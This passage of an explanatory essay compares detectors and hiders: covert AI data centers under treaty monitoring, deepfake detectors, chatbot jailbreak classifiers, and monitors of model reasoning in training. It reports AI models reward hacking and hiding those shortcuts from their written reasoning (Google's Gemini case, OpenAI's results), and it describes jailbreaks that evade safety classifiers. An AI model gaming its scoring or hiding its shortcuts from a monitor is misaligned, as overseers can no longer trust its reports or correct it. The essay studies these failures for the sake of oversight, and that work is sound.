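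This gap is serious because the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would require monitoring any cluster larger than 16 H100s. That threshold is about 1/600 the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably find.

### Spreading out, digging in and blending in

A state could split its chips among many small sites. Baker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that developers are getting better at training models across scattered clusters, which makes hidden clusters harder to find.

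Splitting also gives the monitor more chances to find a site. Suppose it has a 90% chance of finding one site with 100,000 chips. If the state divides the chips equally among 100 sites, a 2.3% chance of finding each still gives the monitor a 90% chance of finding at least one. If the chance per site falls to 0.5%, the monitor finds at least one only 39% of the time. Finding one site would prove the violation but leave 99% of the chips running. To stop the project as well as expose it, the monitor has to find most of the sites, which brings it closer to the attacker's problem.

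Small sites also look like thousands of legitimate ones. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that the world has between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers of 1 megawatt or more. If there are 20,000 and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them, the monitor has 200 false alarms to investigate.

A hider could also build a data center underground. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that satellite images may show the digging but not whether it is for a data center or something else. Such a data center would not have to use grid power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply.

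Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined the most exotic option, a cluster of that size in sealed pods on the seabed. Moving water hides the heat remarkably well:

warming in °C = heat in watts ÷ (4,000,000 × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

A cluster 100 meters wide that releases 200 megawatts of heat would warm the water by 0.3 °C, which is within normal variation, if the current were 0.17 meters per second and the heat mixed through 10 meters of water. Coastal currents are usually faster, which would reduce the warming. Microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers only from within about 5 to 20 kilometers, so they would probably have to be in the cheating state's own waters.

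Building and repairing the pods would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables the pods would need. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, often for a fault that somebody has to fix by hand. Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be an easier place to hide.

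A cryptocurrency mine might hide an AI cluster even better. It has the same steady power demand and much the same cooling, and the United States alone has 137 known sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. An AI cluster in such a building would fool even a perfect image detector, as would an army truck disguised as a dump truck. But an inspector who opened a rack could recognize the chips, and an employee could report them.

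### How much could a state hide?

Monitors can also trace chips through sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. They expect that more work would leave about a million unaccounted for, which would set a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Its Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI, and *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The group's underlying estimate, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, is that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. This 80% interval assumes that both governments act competently.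 The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

The percentages make the problem sound smaller than it is. There are 20.2 million chips today, and 1.5% of them is about 300,000, enough for three clusters of 100,000. *Introducing Plan A* says that the United States could be confident of knowing where at least 98.5% of China's chips are, but a percentage of the world total doesn't support that claim. If China owned a tenth of the world's computing power and hid 1.4% of the world total, it would be hiding 14% of its own.

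Smuggling estimates give a better idea of how reliable sales records are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. The high estimate is more than five times the low one, so sales records can't show that no chips are missing, though a smuggled chip may well be in a known data center.

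### When the hider has to show things

An agreement can oblige the hider to help the finder. The START treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, did this for nuclear missiles. Each side declared how many launchers it had and where it based them. Up to seven times a year, either side could require the other to display the mobile launchers at chosen bases. The other side then had 12 hours to move them into the open and open the garage roofs, so that satellites could count the launchers.

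START also had counting rules that assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so a monitor could count missiles and multiply. It banned concealment that interfered with satellite monitoring, with exceptions such as shelters against the weather. A net that would protect a launcher in a war could therefore be a violation in itself, depending on where it was, even if the monitor never learned what was underneath.

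The ban on concealment does little against a disguise that works, because the monitor has to notice the disguise before it can object. Cooperation can also end. Russia suspended START's successor, New START, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

Similar rules would make AI agreements easier to monitor. If states had to declare every large data center, an undeclared one would be a violation whatever it was computing, and the detector would only have to recognize the building. If states also tracked new chips from the factory, monitors would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible because few companies can make advanced AI chips, the memory they use or the machines that print them.

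Monitors can't yet reliably check what a declared data center is computing. In a 2026 summary, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, says that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown, at least, is fairly easy to see from above. SatVu, which sells thermal images from orbit, told DataCentreNews UK that its images show activity by day and night at 3.5-meter resolution. That is a vendor's description, but a site releasing 100 megawatts of heat should look very different from one that is off.

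For undeclared sites, much depends on how many places inspectors may visit. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 a single number separated the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Suppose inspectors have a list of suspected data centers, five of which are real, and choose among them at random. Here is their chance of visiting at least one real one:

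| Sites on the list | 3 inspections | 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7% | 16% |
| 20 | 60% | 92% |

A detector that shortens the list of suspect sites from 200 to 20 without dropping a real one helps inspectors far more than four extra visits would. A state that expects this can try to lengthen the list again with innocent buildings that look suspicious, but it would have to let inspectors into them. Refusing monitoring would also draw suspicion. Teague and colleagues expect this suspicion to be strong if a state rejected underwater microphones or regular surveys of its seabed.

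In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections a nuclear test ban should allow. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance. An AI agreement could similarly exempt computing clusters too small to find, but the exemption would become more dangerous over time, as better algorithms let developers train the same model with fewer chips.

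## What this means for monitoring AI systems

A developer that monitors its own AI model already knows where the model is. The developer controls the computers, can record every word that goes in or out, and can stop the model at any point to examine it. The hard part is recognizing misbehavior among billions of recorded words.

The hider in this setting may be a person who posts an AI-made picture as genuine, or a user who wants a chatbot's help with something forbidden. It may also be the model itself, if it takes shortcuts that its developer is trying to prevent. The finder's position is different in each case:

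| | Truck on a road | Fake posted online | Request to a chatbot | Model in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the disguise arrive intact? | No, distance and dirt degrade it | Mostly, though platforms compress files | Yes | Yes |
| What can the finder record? | Whatever its sensors pass over | The file | Every word | Every word |
| Can it read the model's internals? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it rerun the case? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

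In the physical tests, much of the finder's advantage came from distance and camera angle, which weakened the attacks. Digital attacks face neither, so their success in the laboratory is a better guide to their success in use. But the finder can also rerun an AI model many times, which a drone crew can't do with a real scene. If a model takes a certain shortcut in 1% of runs, 300 reruns have a 95% chance of containing at least one example, by the same calculation as for video frames. The reruns only help if the monitor can recognize the shortcut when it appears.

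The monitored model may also be at least as capable as the monitor. Developers often use a smaller model as the monitor, because running an equally large one would roughly double the cost. OpenAI has found that its models reason more about oversight as training goes on, and warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in what they write.

### AI-made pictures and voices

Like truck detectors, detectors of AI-made media have had trouble outside closed tests. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. They tested nine free detectors and 22 commercial models on this material. Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

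| Medium | Free detectors, original test sets (average AUC) | Free detectors, circulated material (average AUC) | Best after retraining (accuracy) | Best commercial (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 69% | 82% |

The free detectors scored close to chance. The material was harder than average, because people tended to submit things they couldn't judge for themselves. But trained analysts disagreed about fewer than 10% of the items, so Chandra and colleagues think a good detector should reach at least 90% accuracy, which none of the commercial models did. The audio scores may be too high, since the team sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide whether a recording was fake.

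Retraining on some of the new material recovered much of the loss, at least for audio and video. The poor result for images was partly due to how the team did the retraining. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned one of the same methods better and raised its accuracy by 18 points to 81%, about level with the best commercial model.

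Ordinary handling of AI-made media, unlike blur on a patterned truck, more often hurts the finder, because detectors rely on faint traces that compression can remove. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 fake images and found that fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 0.6. JPEG compression or an image enhancer could significantly reduce their performance. Chandra and colleagues found that retrained audio detectors missed many more fakes when music was playing in the background, so adding a soundtrack to a fake may defeat a detector even if nobody intended it to.

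Audio detectors still struggled with circulated recordings in 2026. For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) gathered recordings of 180 public figures in 14 languages from seven platforms. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a company that sells detectors, reports that eleven academic detectors had equal error rates of 40–50% on this collection. This is the error rate at the threshold where the miss and false-alarm rates are equal, so 50% is no better than chance. The company's own detector had an equal error rate of 0.14% on a standard academic test, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026).

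These figures come from different detectors on different tests, so they don't show how well the company's detector would work on circulated recordings. But a gap that wide would determine whether a platform could act on a detector's reports. If one recording in 100 is fake, about 88% of the recordings flagged by a detector with an error rate of 0.14% are actually fake. With an error rate of 40%, only about 1.5% are.

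### A new disguise every few weeks

A person who wants to pass off a fake doesn't need to know anything about the detector. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) assumes an opponent who uses an image generator released after the detector was trained, and it identifies missed fakes as the main risk. In the cycle of repainting trucks and retraining detectors, the hider had to pay for each new pattern. Here, AI companies develop the new generators for their own reasons, and the hider can use them almost for free.

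New generators also arrive quickly. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested detectors on 14 generators that came out after December 2024, or about one every seven weeks. Its own detector had an AUC of 0.934 on them, compared with 0.961 on a full set of 33 generators. Four earlier methods, retrained on the same data, scored between 0.825 and 0.888 on the newer ones. These losses are modest and much smaller than the collapse in 2024, so a finder with good training data can keep up fairly well. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a system that its developers update continuously.

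On social media, the finder still seems to be losing ground. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) studied misleading posts on X that other users had attached corrections to. Both specialized detectors and general vision-language models became steadily worse at telling AI-made images from authentic ones.

Their data also shows that even a perfect detector of AI-made images would miss most misleading pictures. Of about 66,000 posts with misleading images, 60% used a real photograph with a false caption, and only 16% used an AI-made image. A perfect detector would not flag a real photograph from another war.

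Fakes can do harm even when machines detect them. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compared a listening test from 2021 with one from 2026, in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments. An automatic detector's accuracy fell only from 95.5% to 94.5%, though it was about 84% on speech from two newer families of generators. People recognized fakes about as well as before, but they mistook 36% of the genuine recordings for fakes, up from 27%. A politician caught on tape can therefore benefit from other people's fakes. Geist and Blumenthal's proposal that an army make its real messages look fake relies on the same kind of doubt.

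AI-written text contains fewer clues for a detector than AI-generated images or audio, whose pixels or sound waves might carry traces of the generator. In 2023, OpenAI withdrew its own text detector, which caught 26% of machine-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. Later detectors have done much better on unedited text, but people can edit text without spoiling it more easily than they can edit a photograph.

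### Screening what people ask a chatbot

Chatbot developers are in a stronger position because every request passes through their own computers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, screens conversations with "constitutional classifiers". It trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), caused about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

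*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared that approach with three newer designs. The researchers paid people to attack each system, which is known as red-teaming. Attackers had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The researchers recorded a serious failure when a strategy worked on more than five of the eight questions.

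| System | Added computing cost (older system = 100) | Attack attempts | Serious failures | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, judging requests and answers separately | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that judges them together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

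Judging a request and its answer together helps because either may look harmless alone. It also takes more compute, so the later designs use a lighter first check to decide which conversations deserve a closer look. This resembles the satellite search in which a second filter removed most of the false alarms. The first check can raise many false alarms because it only passes conversations on for closer review. In the final system, the first check passed on about 5.5% of real traffic, and the system as a whole refused 0.05%.

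The first check in that system is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers inside the model while it writes:

score = weights × internal values + constant

The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed those internal values. For a model of moderate size, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In training, they averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't set off an alarm, much as a tracking system starts following an object only after detecting it in several frames.

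Reading the internals also gives the finder something like a second kind of sensor. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's errors overlapped less with a separate classifier's than two such classifiers' errors did with each other. The probe and a classifier together therefore stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than a pair of classifiers that used more compute. But the comparison used a fixed set of recorded attacks, none of them designed against the probe. Published defenses have often failed against adaptive attacks.

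The full system faced new attacks for an estimated 1,736 hours, and no strategy got it to answer all eight questions in enough detail. This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but weaker evidence that it is harder to beat than earlier versions. Attackers found one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. At the failure rate of the two middle systems, they would have expected about 1.7, so finding one is unremarkable. At the oldest system's rate, they would have expected 3.7, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by luck. The reduction in cost is much more certain than any reduction in the failure rate.

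Determined experts can probably still get past the screen. Expert attackers outside the paid program found strategies that worked on every question against the version with two classifiers, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A strategy that evades the classifiers often also makes the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one such strategy and to 49% with another. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find strategies that reduce the model's performance less.

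Anthropic can learn from these attacks faster than an army can learn from its losses, because it has a record of each one and a single update protects every user of the service. It can also run an improved classifier over old conversations to find attacks it missed, although by then the attacker already has the answer. These methods don't work against someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, because the developer can't monitor it there.

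### Google's accidental penalty

Developers also monitor models during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more common. The scoring is never perfect. If the task is to fix a program and the score depends on passing some tests, a model may learn to pass the tests without fixing the program. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking.

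Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that reasoning for signs of a shortcut. In OpenAI research from 2025, described in Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor with access only to a model's actions caught 60% of one type of shortcut, while one with access to the reasoning as well caught 95%.

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record, even when nobody has trained the model to change it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested models on questions with hints slipped into them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News.

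In October 2026, Google described what happened when training did put pressure on the reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning as well. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main passage. To estimate the effect of the mistake, Google analyzed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of that run:

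- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Hacks probably became more common during the run, though anyone judging it by the words alone would have concluded that the penalty was working very well. If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to about 46.

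Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the reasoning so that the penalty could no longer apply to it. The model kept mentioning hacks in its reasoning about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change, rather than something else about the training. The evidence is only two small runs, but it agrees with OpenAI's earlier result. When OpenAI penalized a model's reasoning in training, the model took fewer shortcuts but didn't stop taking them, and it no longer mentioned them in its reasoning.

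At the end of Google's run, almost two-thirds of the hacks still showed up in the reasoning, so the monitor still had some use. But the developer couldn't have known from the reasoning alone that the monitor's miss rate had more than tripled.

### How hiding can arise without a hider

The Russian crews painted their trucks to fool a detector, but Google's case doesn't require intent from anyone, including the model. Training makes high-scoring behavior more common, and a shortcut scores better when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it.

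A simplified model of training shows the process. Say an honest attempt at a hard task earns 0.4 points on average and a shortcut earns 0.9. The developer deducts one point whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut, so an open shortcut earns −0.1 and a silent one keeps its 0.9. In each round, training changes how common each behavior is according to its score:

new share ∝ old share × e^(score)

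The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the three shares always add up to 100%. If 20% of attempts are shortcuts at the start, and about one in nine of those is silent, the shares develop like this:

| Round | Honest attempts | Open shortcuts | Silent shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.0% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| After 2 | 86.5% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| After 5 | 73.9% | 1.3% | 24.8% |

At first the penalty reduces shortcuts from 20% to under 14%, and a developer who stopped checking at that point would think it had worked. By the fifth round, shortcuts are more common than they were at the start, and the monitor detects hardly any of them.

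The result depends on silent shortcuts existing and scoring higher than honest work. If the developer improved the tests until a shortcut earned only 0.2 points, honest attempts would gradually replace silent shortcuts. Fixing the scoring is therefore safer than penalizing the confession. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help developers notice such a trend early.

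Retraining, which helps finders in most of the other cases, can thus work against them here. A developer can improve its monitor by retraining it, as Ukraine does with its truck detectors. But if the developer trains the *model* on the monitor's verdicts, it acts like a hider who tests disguises on a captured drone and keeps the ones the detector misses. A training run may include millions of such trials.

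The same risk probably applies to monitors that read a model's internals. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal during reward hacking and probes that detect it while the model is working. Goodfire sells tools for examining models, so it has an interest in the result, but Anthropic's probes also worked well. A probe like this could catch some shortcuts that the model leaves out of its written reasoning. But if a developer penalized the model based on the probe's readings, training would favor any shortcut that didn't produce the signal.

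Google's approach is to avoid penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. This removes the direct pressure on the model to write reasoning that passes the monitor, but a developer who uses a monitor will still act on what it reports. If the developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that raises the fewest alarms, it also selects for reasoning that passes the monitor, though with ten trials instead of millions.
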